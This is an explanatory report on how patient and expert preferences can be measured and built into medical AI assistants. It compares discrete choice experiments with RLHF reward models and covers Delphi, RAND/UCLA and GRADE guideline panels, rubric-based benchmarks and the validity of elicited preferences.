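A computer finds the weights that make the respondents' choices most probable. Suppose these are −0.40 for each missed emergency and −0.02 for each needless referral.

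| Assistant | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 | −0.80 − 1.20 = −2.00 |
| B | 4 | 20 | −1.60 − 0.40 = −2.00 |
| B after an update | 4 | 10 | −1.60 − 0.20 = −1.80 |

Dividing one weight by the other gives the rate at which people trade one attribute for the other. Since 0.40/0.02 = 20, respondents would accept 20 needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency. A misses two fewer emergencies than B but makes 40 more needless referrals, so their scores are equal and respondents should choose each half the time. If an update cuts B's needless referrals to 10, B scores 0.20 higher than A, and respondents should choose it about 55% of the time. When one of the attributes is a price, the same division gives the amount people would pay for an improvement.

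A tie like this can occur even when respondents disagree sharply. Suppose half the respondents have weights of −0.60 on missed emergencies and −0.01 on needless referrals, and the other half have weights of −0.20 and −0.03. The average weights are still −0.40 and −0.02. The first, more cautious half would accept 60 needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency, and would choose A over the original B 69% of the time. The other half would accept fewer than seven needless referrals, and would choose B 69% of the time.

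Economists have two common ways to measure how preferences differ between people. A mixed logit assumes that people's weights follow a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates its centre and width. A latent class model divides respondents into a few groups and estimates separate weights for each. Zhang and colleagues found several studies of medical AI that used both.

### Which standards apply

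Several organisations have written standards for this kind of research. ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, publishes good-practice reports on preference methods. FDA's draft lists these reports as useful reading but does not endorse them. The DIRECT checklist for reporting discrete choice experiments (DCEs) has 26 yes-or-no items in seven areas, from the purpose of the study to the statistical analysis.

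Zhang and colleagues applied DIRECT to the 27 papers in their review. On average, the papers reported 84% of the items on the checklist, but only 14 properly reported randomisation. DIRECT assesses how fully researchers describe what they did, so a paper can score well even if they chose the wrong attributes.

The current US guidance on patient preferences about medical devices is FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), which the agency finalized on 30 March. It replaces guidance from 2016 and covers decisions throughout a device's life, from permission for early trials to enforcement. Companies do not have to submit preference data, and the guidance is not binding on them or the agency.

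The drug guideline, E22, is still a draft. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug regulation across countries, endorsed the text for consultation in November 2025, and FDA issued it in February 2026, labeled "Not for implementation". RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* reports that the guideline was still in progress at the council's June meeting. ISPOR's *ICH E22*, a conference session description, gives 2027 as the expected date for the final version. It also says there are few concrete cases of regulators acknowledging that preference evidence played a part in a drug decision.

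Both regulatory documents concern evidence about products, so a developer who only wants preference data to train an assistant could ignore them. But their advice on choosing attributes and recruiting respondents would be just as useful for training.

### A reward model is also a choice model

The formula in the triage example is the one that developers use to train reward models. Both come from random utility theory, which treats the value of an option to a person as the sum of two parts:

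*U* = *V* + *ε*

*V* is the part that everyone shares. The other part, *ε*, covers whatever differs between people or moments, such as private tastes or a misread line. Each person chooses the option with the larger total, so they choose A over B whenever A's advantage in *V* is larger than B's advantage in *ε*.

To get a probability, the researcher has to assume a shape for *ε*. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic, which gives:

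P(A chosen over B) = P(*ε*B − *ε*A < *V*A − *V*B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*V*A − *V*B)))

Economists call this model the logit, and AI researchers call it the Bradley-Terry model (Zhang and Ying, 2024, *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*). If *ε* follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the probit model, which dates back to the 1920s.

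In a DCE, *V* is a weighted sum of a few attributes, while in RLHF it is the reward that a neural network computes from a question and an answer. The fitting is also the same, because the penalty that a developer minimises when training a reward model is the negative of the economists' log-likelihood. If a developer replaced the text of each answer with the two numbers from the triage study and cut the network down to two weights, training it on the respondents' choices would give weights of −0.40 and −0.02.

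The two methods therefore share several weaknesses. One is that the weights depend on how consistently people choose as well as on what they want. Suppose another group of respondents also thinks a missed emergency is as bad as 20 needless referrals, but fills in the survey after a night shift. Their choices are more random, so the weights might be −0.20 and −0.01, and the updated B would beat A only 52% of the time. Economists can still compare the two groups by the ratio of their weights, which remains 20, although Zhang and colleagues found that few DCEs of medical AI looked for differences in consistency. A reward model usually has no such ratio to check. A small gap between two rewards may mean that the answers are about equally good, or that the annotators were tired.

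Both models also assume that people who prefer X to Y and Y to Z will usually prefer X to Z. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that real annotators break this rule when different features decide different comparisons. Suppose three replies to the knee question make five, seven and nine useful points in 100, 200 and 300 words. An annotator might not notice a difference of two points, and so prefer the shorter reply when she compares the first with the second and the second with the third. But she notices that the third makes four more points than the first and prefers it, so no set of three rewards can reproduce all her choices.

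Both methods also have trouble when people disagree. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of annotator behind a dataset. Annotators have to rank three or more answers to make that possible. Economists who fit a mixed logit or latent class model to pairwise choices have a somewhat easier task, because they know which choices came from the same person and have only a few attributes to explain. But they have to assume the shape of the distribution of preferences or the number of groups in advance, so the differences they find depend partly on that assumption.

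### What the data can and cannot show

Discrete choice experiments and RLHF differ mainly in what people choose between. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers decide exactly how the two options differ. In RLHF, people compare whole replies, such as the two knee replies earlier in this report, which differ in length, layout and recommendation at once. Thousands of comparisons only partly separate the effects of these differences, because longer answers also tend to be more complete.

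DCE respondents can also compare consequences that annotators never see. An annotator who reads one reply advising a trip to hospital sees a careful answer, but can't tell that the same caution might send 60 of every 1,000 users to hospital unnecessarily. A missed emergency is just as hard to spot when the reply sounds sensible and the patient's symptoms are vague. Annotators could weigh these rates only if someone measured them and included them in the task, which would make it similar to a DCE.

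The results of a discrete choice experiment (DCE) are easier to challenge than a reward model's scores. If the designers valued a missed emergency at 20 needless referrals, a patient group can see that number and argue that it should be 50. A reward model has no single number for a missed emergency. Its developer can test it on pairs of answers that differ in one respect, but this shows only how it scores those pairs.

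Health economists and AI developers also choose respondents differently. In its draft, FDA normally expects a sample that represents the patients who might use the drug. It warns that people from online panels, advocacy groups or specialist clinics may not be typical, and asks for particular attention to groups that are less likely to take part. It also says that studies of healthcare professionals should not replace studies of patients. AI developers hire annotators for their skills and availability. That makes sense for judging whether an answer is correct, but neither the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT nor the 262 physicians behind HealthBench were a sample of patients. DCEs do not always survey patients either. Of the 27 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only five surveyed patients, and most surveyed the general public.

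A great advantage of reward models over DCEs is that they can score text directly. A developer can give one an answer to an unanticipated question and get a reward in a fraction of a second. The reward can reflect a patronising tone or a missing warning, as long as annotators reacted to such things in the training data. A DCE cannot score a reply until someone has estimated what would happen to patients who followed it.

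A DCE also covers only the attributes its designers chose. The triage study has no weight for how long people wait, what a hospital visit costs them or whether the assistant explains itself. Respondents may fill these gaps from their own experience. One might picture a needless referral as an hour in a waiting room, and another as a large bill. The weight of −0.02 then mixes the two, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Adding attributes helps up to a point, but people struggle to compare options with a dozen features. Researchers sometimes show only a few attributes in each choice, but they must then assume that respondents ignore the rest.

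People may not act as they say they would in a survey. A discrete choice experiment (DCE) collects stated preferences, which are answers to hypothetical questions, while revealed preferences come from real choices.

### Putting the weights into training

A developer can write values directly into the reward instead of learning them from annotators' choices. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, did this with models that ask questions before they act. They built three simulated tasks: reviewing a request for more medication, investigating chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. The simulator hides the patient's true condition. The model asks for one finding at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, and then commits to an action. Its reward is:

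*R* = *U*(condition, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

If the action has a utility of 0.90 and the model asked three questions, the reward is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Another question is worth asking only if it is expected to raise the utility of the final action by more than 0.03. Because Murphy and Saenz had set every number, they could calculate the best strategy and compare the trained models with it.

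Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. Training on this reward alone often raised the average score while making the model worse at gathering information. The model committed to a decision too early, sometimes after a single question, and failed on rare emergencies. In one case of abdominal pain that they chose as an illustration, the best strategy was to ask for four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the trained model asked for one.

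Murphy and Saenz then gave the model extra credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. For example, a question would earn credit if the answer moved the odds between two conditions from 50-50 to 90-10, but not if the model had already asked it. In the task on chest and abdominal pain, models trained this way scored higher under the original reward in all three training runs. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the results provide little evidence about emergencies. The right amount of credit also varied between tasks, and too much made the model ask needless questions. Developers therefore have to check what the model learned, even if they started with the right values.

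Murphy and Saenz describe their utilities as "experimental design choices". They did not ask anyone for these values, and their simulator does not model patients' preferences. That is reasonable in a study of how training works, but the same numbers would matter a lot in a real assistant. Suppose the difference in utility between treating an emergency and missing it is 1. With a penalty of 0.03 per question, asking 1,000 users one extra question each would reduce total utility as much as missing 30 emergencies, and few patients would accept that many missed emergencies to save a little time.

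Economists have usually worried more than AI researchers about where such numbers come from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture" that tries to estimate what people want, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture" that usually takes the reward as given and looks for the best way to maximise it. A developer who trains an assistant on elicited values needs to do both the estimation and the optimisation.

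In a real assistant, the utility of an action would be the expected utility of its outcomes. Trials and patient records can supply the probabilities, but the utilities of the outcomes should be elicited, preferably from the people who will live with them. The standard gamble and the time trade-off suit lasting states of health, such as disability after a stroke. A discrete choice experiment is better for comparing a missed emergency with a wasted trip or a longer conversation, because these are hard to express as years of life.

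In the triage example, only the ratio of 20 to 1 needs to go into the reward. The developer could subtract 1 for a missed emergency and 0.05 for a needless referral. A rubric could use the same ratio, with 10 points off for a missed emergency and half a point off for a needless referral. If *p* is the chance that a user is having an emergency, the assistant should refer whenever the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of referring:

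*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 0.05

This holds when *p* is above 1/21, or 4.8%. The cautious half of the respondents, with their ratio of 60 to 1, would want a referral above 1.6%, and the other half only above 13%. Both halves would refer a user with a 30% chance of an emergency, and neither would refer a user with a 1% chance. They disagree about a user at 10%, so that decision is preference-sensitive and depends on whose weights the developer used.

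One reason for caution is that the respondents were choosing between assistants for 1,000 strangers, and might feel differently if they had chest pain themselves. The simple logit also assumes that the sixth missed emergency is exactly as bad as the first. The two attributes leave a lot out too, so an assistant scored only on these penalties could get a perfect score while being rude or asking every user 40 questions. The developer would still need a reward model or a rubric for how the assistant communicates, and would have to decide how many points of good communication are worth one missed emergency.

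### Choice experiments on chatbots

Researchers have begun to run DCEs on the models themselves. Yi, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Chatbots Choose Medical Solutions*, gave six chatbots choices that varied in seven attributes of medical communication, repeated the experiment 150 times with each, and fitted a mixed logit. Overall, the chatbots gave a lot of weight to empathy, accurate diagnosis and clear treatment advice, and less to speed and privacy. Their emphasis differed, with ChatGPT stressing cost, Gemini accurate diagnosis, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao clear treatment advice.

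Yi and colleagues calculated the chatbots' willingness to pay, which is hard to interpret because chatbots have no money. The 150 repetitions are less informative than 150 respondents would be. They show how consistently one model answers a question, but not whether rewording the question would change its answer. A chatbot may also pick the more empathetic of two descriptions but still write cold replies.

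The method would be more useful if researchers gave the same choices to patients and to an assistant. Suppose patients would accept 20 needless referrals to avoid one missed emergency, while the assistant's choices imply that it would accept only five. If the assistant made the same trade-off when giving advice, it would refer users only when their chance of an emergency exceeded one in six. The developer could test whether it does so by using simulated patients whose risks are known.

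## How do guideline panels reach recommendations, and could an assistant be trained the same way?

Even when researchers know how patients weigh an operation against another year of knee pain, someone has to combine those preferences with trial results and decide what to advise. In medicine, that is usually a guideline panel, a group of clinicians, researchers and sometimes patients who write recommendations for others to follow. A developer who decides how a medical assistant should answer does similar work, usually with fewer rules.

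### Delphi: rate, compare, rate again

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to make better forecasts, for example of how technology would change warfare. Since the 1980s, medicine has used it more than any other field. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers.

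Suppose a health service wants rules for how an assistant should answer people with knee pain. The organisers first ask a group of experts to suggest rules. Each expert then rates every suggestion, perhaps from 1 to 9 for importance, and explains the ratings without knowing who else is taking part. The organisers send each expert a summary of their own ratings, the group's ratings and the reasons people gave, and everyone can then change their answers. The organisers repeat this until the ratings settle, enough experts agree or they reach a fixed number of rounds. They should decide in advance what counts as agreement, such as 75% of ratings being above 7.

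Anonymity makes it easier to hold an unpopular view and to drop a view without embarrassment. Two or three rounds are usually enough. With more rounds, panellists drop out, and some who stay may move towards the majority just to finish.

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend Delphi for questions where expert opinion is the only evidence, and warn against it where the evidence is already strong. Delphi would suit a question like how soon an assistant should mention surgery to someone who has asked only about exercises. A developer shouldn't use it to find out how often knee replacements fail, because patient registries record that.

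### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi to find out how many medical procedures doctors were performing for poor reasons. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside.

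The organisers first review the evidence and draw up a list of "indications", which are detailed descriptions of types of patient. One indication for heart surgery describes someone with two diseased arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications to more than 3,000.

The panel often has nine members, who first rate each indication at home from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet for a day or two with a moderator, discuss the indications on which they differ, and individually rate every indication again. The moderator doesn't push for consensus. The meeting is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from differences caused by fatigue or misunderstanding.

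The median of the second ratings, which is the middle one when they are put in order, determines the result:

- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

By the usual definition, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three members give a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three give one of 7 to 9.

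Here is an invented panel on knee replacement. The patient has severe arthritis on an X-ray, and exercise and painkillers have not helped enough.

| Round and patient | Ratings in order | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: any such patient | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain (disagreement) |
| Round 2: pain wakes the patient most nights | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Appropriate |
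| Round 2: pain only on long walks | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Uncertain |

The first-round median of 7 would have made the operation appropriate, but three low ratings and five high ones count as disagreement. At the meeting, the panel learns that the low raters were picturing a patient who has pain only on long walks, while the others were picturing one whose pain prevents sleep. The panel therefore splits the indication in two, as the method allows, and rates both. It now rates the operation appropriate for the patient who can't sleep and uncertain for the patient who has pain only on long walks. A developer who took a majority vote after the first round would have recorded five of nine doctors in favour of surgery, without learning that the low and high raters had different patients in mind.

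"Uncertain" can mean several things. A member may give a 5 because the benefits and harms are about equal, or because they can't judge. A panel that splits into two camps also produces an uncertain result.

Calling a procedure "appropriate" means only that it is worth doing. Some panels hold another round on whether it is also necessary, meaning that not offering it would be improper care.

These ratings depend on value judgments as well as facts. Members weigh harms such as pain, anxiety and time lost from work, and Fitch and colleagues tell them to imagine an average patient. A rating of 8 for knee replacement therefore includes a doctor's view of how much disruption the pain relief is worth.

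### GRADE and the strength of a recommendation

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, keeps the evidence and the values apart for longer. More than 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization. Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, describe a form that a panel fills in on the way from the evidence to a recommendation. The panel considers:

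- how serious the problem is;
- how large the benefits and harms are, and how certain the evidence is;
- how much people value the main outcomes, and how much they differ;
- whether the benefits outweigh the harms;
- what the treatment costs and whether it is worth the money;
- how it affects health equity;
- whether patients, clinicians and others would accept it, and whether it is feasible.

For each criterion, the panel records the evidence, its judgement and any further reasoning.

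Their main example is whether people who take warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, should switch to dabigatran. Both drugs prevent clots, but warfarin requires frequent blood tests and limits what people can eat. In a large trial lasting about two years, dabigatran led to an estimated 11 fewer strokes and other dangerous clots per 1,000 people. There may also have been four fewer major bleeds and four more heart attacks, though chance could explain both differences. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate, mainly because people in the trial knew who was taking warfarin.

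The panel then needed the health economists' work. A review of studies found that avoiding a stroke matters about three times as much to typical patients as avoiding a major gastrointestinal bleed, so preventing 11 strokes is worth about as much to them as preventing 33 such bleeds. The panel had less evidence on the burden of taking warfarin, but thought that patients probably differ a good deal in how much they mind it. Dabigatran would also cost about €30 million more per year than warfarin for 66,000 patients.

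The panel suggested switching only for patients whose warfarin was not working steadily even though they took it properly, and staying on warfarin for the others, because switching might do little or nothing to reduce their risk of stroke. Both recommendations were conditional. By contrast, a panel in another example made a strong recommendation that people at high risk of stroke take an anticoagulant such as warfarin or dabigatran rather than aspirin, because the strokes prevented clearly outweighed the extra bleeding.

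All or almost all informed patients would want to follow a strong recommendation. Most would also want to follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so the clinician should take time to find out what the patient values. A table in the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* sets out these meanings for patients and doctors. Guyatt (2025) adds in *Core GRADE 7* that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is moderate or high, and should state the values behind each recommendation.

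A panel's recommendation also depends on whom it is advising. A panel that advises a national health service has to count the full cost of dabigatran, the newer drug. Alonso-Coello and colleagues note that a panel advising individual patients with good insurance might recommend dabigatran on the same evidence, because it is easier to take. A developer who builds a guideline into an assistant may therefore also build in a health service's budget constraints.

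### What panels do that annotators don't

A RAND/UCLA panel starts with a review of the evidence, so that every member has read the same studies. Annotators in RLHF usually start with a question and two answers, and the method doesn't require them to know the studies or look them up. In ClinAlign, Ant Group's training project, physicians had perhaps a minute for each vote.

Panel members also have to hear one another's reasons. The three ClinAlign physicians voted separately on each pair of answers. This is cheaper than a meeting, but if one dissenter has noticed a dangerous drug interaction, the other two won't hear about it. Lyu and colleagues had physicians check one another's work only later, on the rubrics.

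Guideline organisations commonly ask panel members to declare financial interests, so that readers can learn whether a surgeon who recommends an implant has taken money from its manufacturer. RLHF has no such step unless the developer adds one. Financial declarations also miss differences between specialties. Fitch and colleagues report that in mixed panels, the doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties, with primary care doctors lowest. A developer who recorded annotators' specialties could check whether surgeons are more likely than general practitioners to choose the reply that recommends knee surgery.

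Finally, a panel publishes a statement that others can challenge. A cardiologist who thinks the dabigatran panel gave too much weight to cost can find that judgement on the form and argue with it. A patient who thinks an assistant recommends surgery too readily has no such document to examine if the tendency came from thousands of separate votes. Published rubrics partly solve this, although a rubric can award 8 points for mentioning surgical risks without any stated reason for choosing 8 rather than 4.

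### How well panels work

These advantages don't guarantee good recommendations. Researchers have tested the RAND/UCLA method in several ways, and Fitch and colleagues, who have used it themselves, summarise the results.

In one study, researchers randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels that rated the same list of indications, once for procedures that restore blood flow to the heart and once for hysterectomy (removal of the womb). The three heart panels agreed well. The hysterectomy panels agreed less than they should have, though about as well as with other methods. There were far more good trials of the heart procedures. This suggests that panels are least reliable when evidence is scarce, which is also when people most need them.

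Panels can agree and still be wrong, so comparing their ratings with later trial results is a better test. In 1984, a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear arteries in the neck, when only one randomised trial had been done. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. But those indications covered only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, so the ratings for most patients remained untested.

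Another study followed heart patients who needed a procedure according to a panel's criteria. After statistical adjustment, those who received it had lower mortality than those who did not. But the study was not randomized, and doctors may have avoided operating on people who were frailer in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Some guideline experts now distrust consensus that doesn't rest on a formal review of the evidence. The *United European Gastroenterology Journal* now publishes guidelines only if they strictly follow GRADE, on the grounds that expert opinion is subjective and prone to bias, and may not reflect the best evidence.

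The threshold for consensus can be arbitrary too. Of the 100 Delphi studies that Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) examined, about 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The group that wrote a guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy required more than 60% of its members to agree, according to *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension*. When Khodyakov's team compared five types of consensus measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

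In the invented knee panel, for example, eight of the nine ratings for the patient who can't sleep were 7 or higher. That counts as agreement under RAND/UCLA, and it would easily pass a rule requiring 60% of ratings to be 7 or higher. But only five of the nine, or 56%, were above 7, so the same panel would have failed to reach consensus under a rule requiring 75% of ratings to be above 7.

Strong personalities are another risk. Delphi guards against them by keeping members anonymous, but members of a RAND/UCLA panel lose that anonymity when they meet. Fitch and colleagues advise moderators to avoid eye contact with aggressive members and call on other people, and they say good leadership largely controls the problem. The private second rating should also help, but a junior doctor may still find it harder to give a 3 after hearing a famous surgeon defend a 9.

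Patients have had little say in many panels. Members of RAND/UCLA panels are typically physicians recommended by medical societies. Panels that use GRADE are supposed to consider patients' values, but they can do so by reading studies, without including patients. Structured frameworks seem to help. *Evidence to decision frameworks enabled structured and explicit development of healthcare recommendations* found that organisations whose guidance included such a framework listed more of the relevant criteria, especially values, equity and acceptability. This finding concerns what organisations tell panels to do, which may differ from what panels actually do.

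Panels are also slow. Fitch and colleagues allow at least six months for an evidence review from scratch, and a new trial or surgical technique can make the ratings outdated. The main complaint about the GRADE form is that it is complex and takes extra resources. Alonso-Coello and colleagues reply that the judgements themselves are complex, and that panels can take shortcuts when the answer is obvious. One panel didn't need a detailed review of every criterion to recommend faecal transplants for a dangerous recurrent gut infection, because the benefit was so large and the harms so small.

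A panel could decide on a few hundred rules or recommendations that apply to many answers, about as many items as a short RAND/UCLA list has, but it could not work through every answer that a model writes in training.

### From a recommendation to an assistant's behaviour

GRADE and RAND/UCLA results can guide what an assistant does as well as what it knows. Here is one possible translation:

| Panel's result | Assistant's behaviour | Example |
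|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | Recommend the option by default and explain why | An anticoagulant rather than aspirin for someone at high risk of stroke |
| Conditional recommendation | Say which option the panel favours, then discuss what matters to the patient | Switching from warfarin to dabigatran |
| Uncertain rating | Present the reasonable options without a default, and say why experts are uncertain | Knee replacement for pain only on long walks |

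A developer could write these behaviours into rubrics and train on them. On the warfarin question, an answer might earn 6 points for asking how much the blood tests bother the patient and lose 6 for telling everyone to switch. On the aspirin question, an answer might earn 8 points for clearly recommending an anticoagulant instead. An assistant that answered both with a neutral list of pros and cons would rightly score badly on the aspirin question, because a long discussion of values mostly hides good advice when nearly every informed patient would choose the same treatment.

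A default still has to leave room for refusal, because "almost all" patients does not mean all of them. Someone whose job carries a high risk of injury, for example, may have a strong reason to avoid an anticoagulant. The RAND/UCLA category closest to a strong recommendation is "necessary", so a developer should not treat every "appropriate" rating as a strong recommendation.

An assistant needs the panel's reason for labelling a recommendation "conditional" as well as the label itself, because the reason affects what it should discuss with the patient. A panel may choose the label because patients want different things, because the evidence is poor or because the treatment costs too much. Asking about values helps most in the first case. If the evidence is poor, the assistant should say so, since the patient's answers can't show whether the drug works. If the panel was worried about a health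 service's budget, the assistant should explain this to a patient who would pay nothing extra for dabigatran.

The same goes for an uncertain rating, which can mean that doctors disagree about an operation or that nobody has studied people like the patient. These reasons are useful to the patient in different ways, and an assistant that says only "the evidence is mixed" doesn't tell the patient which one applies.

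The assistant also has to work out which recommendation applies to a patient. Fitch and colleagues found that doctors had trouble matching real patients to a printed list of indications, and by the end of the 1990s researchers in Lausanne had put panel ratings on a website to make this easier. A language model could ask for missing details in conversation, such as whether pain disturbs the patient's sleep. If it guesses them instead, it may apply a sound recommendation to a patient it doesn't fit.

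### Rules that panels have written for models

Several projects in 2026 had groups of physicians agree on criteria for medical models. The projects described here used discussion, review and links to evidence rather than anonymous Delphi rounds.

ClinAlign comes closest to training an assistant on a panel's rules. Lyu and colleagues refined its 119 principles with physicians until they reached consensus. Under one principle, when a case might be urgent, the assistant should explain the possible danger calmly, then give the next steps in order, including when and where to seek care. About 23 principles apply to an average question. A small model trained with rubrics made from the principles did slightly better than one trained with rubrics that physicians had corrected individually, which suggests that a short list of agreed rules can replace much of the individual correction. The result doesn't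 show that the principles worked because of consensus, since nobody compared them with principles that one physician had written alone.

The other projects wrote criteria for testing models. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues used expert interviews, earlier research and existing evaluation methods to write 73 shared criteria on matters such as safety, communication and fairness. Physicians then added criteria for each case. Every criterion counts equally, so missing a dangerous dose lowers a model's score no more than missing a piece of follow-up advice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for later work.

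In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three radiation oncologists who specialise in nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer of the upper throat, discussed what makes a good decision at each phase of care. They turned their conclusions into templates for patient-specific criteria, then checked that each criterion tested only one thing. Radiotherapy is the main treatment for this cancer, so radiation oncologists were an obvious choice, but a surgeon or a family doctor might have set some of the criteria differently. Fitch and colleagues report that single-discipline panels tend to rate more procedures as appropriate than mixed panels do.

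Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese test with 1,536 items, is the project that ties its criteria most closely to evidence. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage in a specific version of a source. Physicians wrote the criteria, and an AI system checked each one against a controlled collection of evidence, flagging those with too little support and those whose evidence didn't fit the patient. The physicians then revised the criteria and sent them back for another check. Anyone who disputes a criterion can look up the passage behind it, much as a reader of a GRADE form can.

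Their results show why an assistant that has memorised guidelines may still give poor advice. Ten models answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations correctly. They earned 29% to 66% of the available points when they had to apply evidence to a described patient, and 18% to 45% on real laboratory reports that didn't state the clinical problem. On those reports, they averaged 77% for picking out the important information but only 16% for making recommendations.

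Comparing open-ended scores with multiple-choice scores isn't perfectly fair, because full marks are harder to get on open-ended answers. Longer answers also scored higher in the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested for this. Some criteria required a citation, so a model could lose points for correct advice that didn't include one. The physicians who graded a sample of the answers agreed least about whether a model had applied the evidence properly. A panel that wants to govern an assistant's advice would therefore have to write down what following its recommendation looks like for particular patients, in enough detail that two doctors would usually give the same answer the same mark.

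## Do the answers reflect what people value?

Pairwise ratings, choice experiments and expert panels all rely on people's answers to questions. Survey researchers and psychologists have known for sixty years that people often answer questions they have never considered, putting together a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Those who use the answers generally treat them as views the respondents already held. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

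### Preferences that people make up when asked

In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply this research to the human feedback that AI developers collect.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Suppose an annotator sees two correct replies about storing insulin, one of which mentions the fridge in its first sentence and the other in its second. She doesn't care which is better, but she has to choose, so she clicks on one. Next week she might click on the other, and the developer would record a preference both times.

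A framing effect occurs when the wording of a fact changes what people choose. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but refuse it when told that 10% die.

In a preference reversal, a person picks A over B in a direct choice but gives B the higher score. Suppose a patient compares a mild painkiller that rarely causes nausea with a strong one that often does. When she chooses between them, she imagines feeling sick and takes the mild one. When she scores each drug from 0 to 100, she thinks mainly about pain relief and gives the strong one more points. The drug an assistant recommends would then depend on whether it was trained on her choices or her scores.

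These effects matter most when people weigh health outcomes against each other, because they can't look up the right answer the way a doctor can look up a safe dose.

A preference that someone has only just formed can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. A patient who has talked to people who had the operation and then slept on the decision has also constructed a preference, but on a better basis than a survey question provides. Answers are a problem when they reflect no preference at all or depend on something irrelevant, such as which reply came first.

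### Internal checks on choice experiments

Health economists often add questions to a discrete choice experiment (DCE) to test whether people are answering sensibly. Thomas, Marsh and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences of patients and physicians in the United States*, surveyed 151 physicians who treat follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, and 200 patients whose lymphoma had returned or stopped responding to treatment. Everyone made eight choices between two hypothetical treatments and then answered two test questions.

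One test, a dominance test, offered two equally convenient treatments, one of which worked better and had lower risks. In this test, 90% of the patients and 87% of the physicians chose the better treatment. The other test repeated the third of the eight choices, and 82% of the patients and 78% of the physicians gave the same answer both times.

These figures may understate how many people were guessing, because a person who picks at random passes a dominance test half the time. If everyone who failed was guessing, then about as many others guessed and passed, and roughly a fifth of the patients and a quarter of the physicians were guessing in total. If those who failed had only misread one question, most of their other answers are probably fine.

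The repeated question is also hard to interpret. If every patient picks her favourite 90% of the time, her two answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is what Thomas and colleagues found. But 82% would also match if 64% of the patients always picked their favourite and the other 36% answered at random. A single repeated question cannot distinguish a sample in which everyone is slightly inconsistent from one in which about a third have no preference. Repeating several questions would help, because the patients with no preference would keep contradicting themselves.

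Passing both tests doesn't show that a person weighed everything. A patient would pass even if they always picked the treatment that held the cancer back longest and never read about the side effects.

Many researchers don't report any validity checks. *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments* (Merlo, van Driel and Hall, 2020) covers 34 such experiments with primary care professionals. Researchers explicitly investigated validity in only ten of them. Some used dominance tests or repeated questions. Others looked for people who rushed, or checked whether people who preferred X to Y and Y to Z also preferred X to Z.

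### Do choice experiments predict what people do?

Internal checks show whether people's answers are consistent. External validity is whether the results hold outside the survey. Researchers usually test it by comparing the choices a discrete choice experiment (DCE) predicts with the choices people later make.

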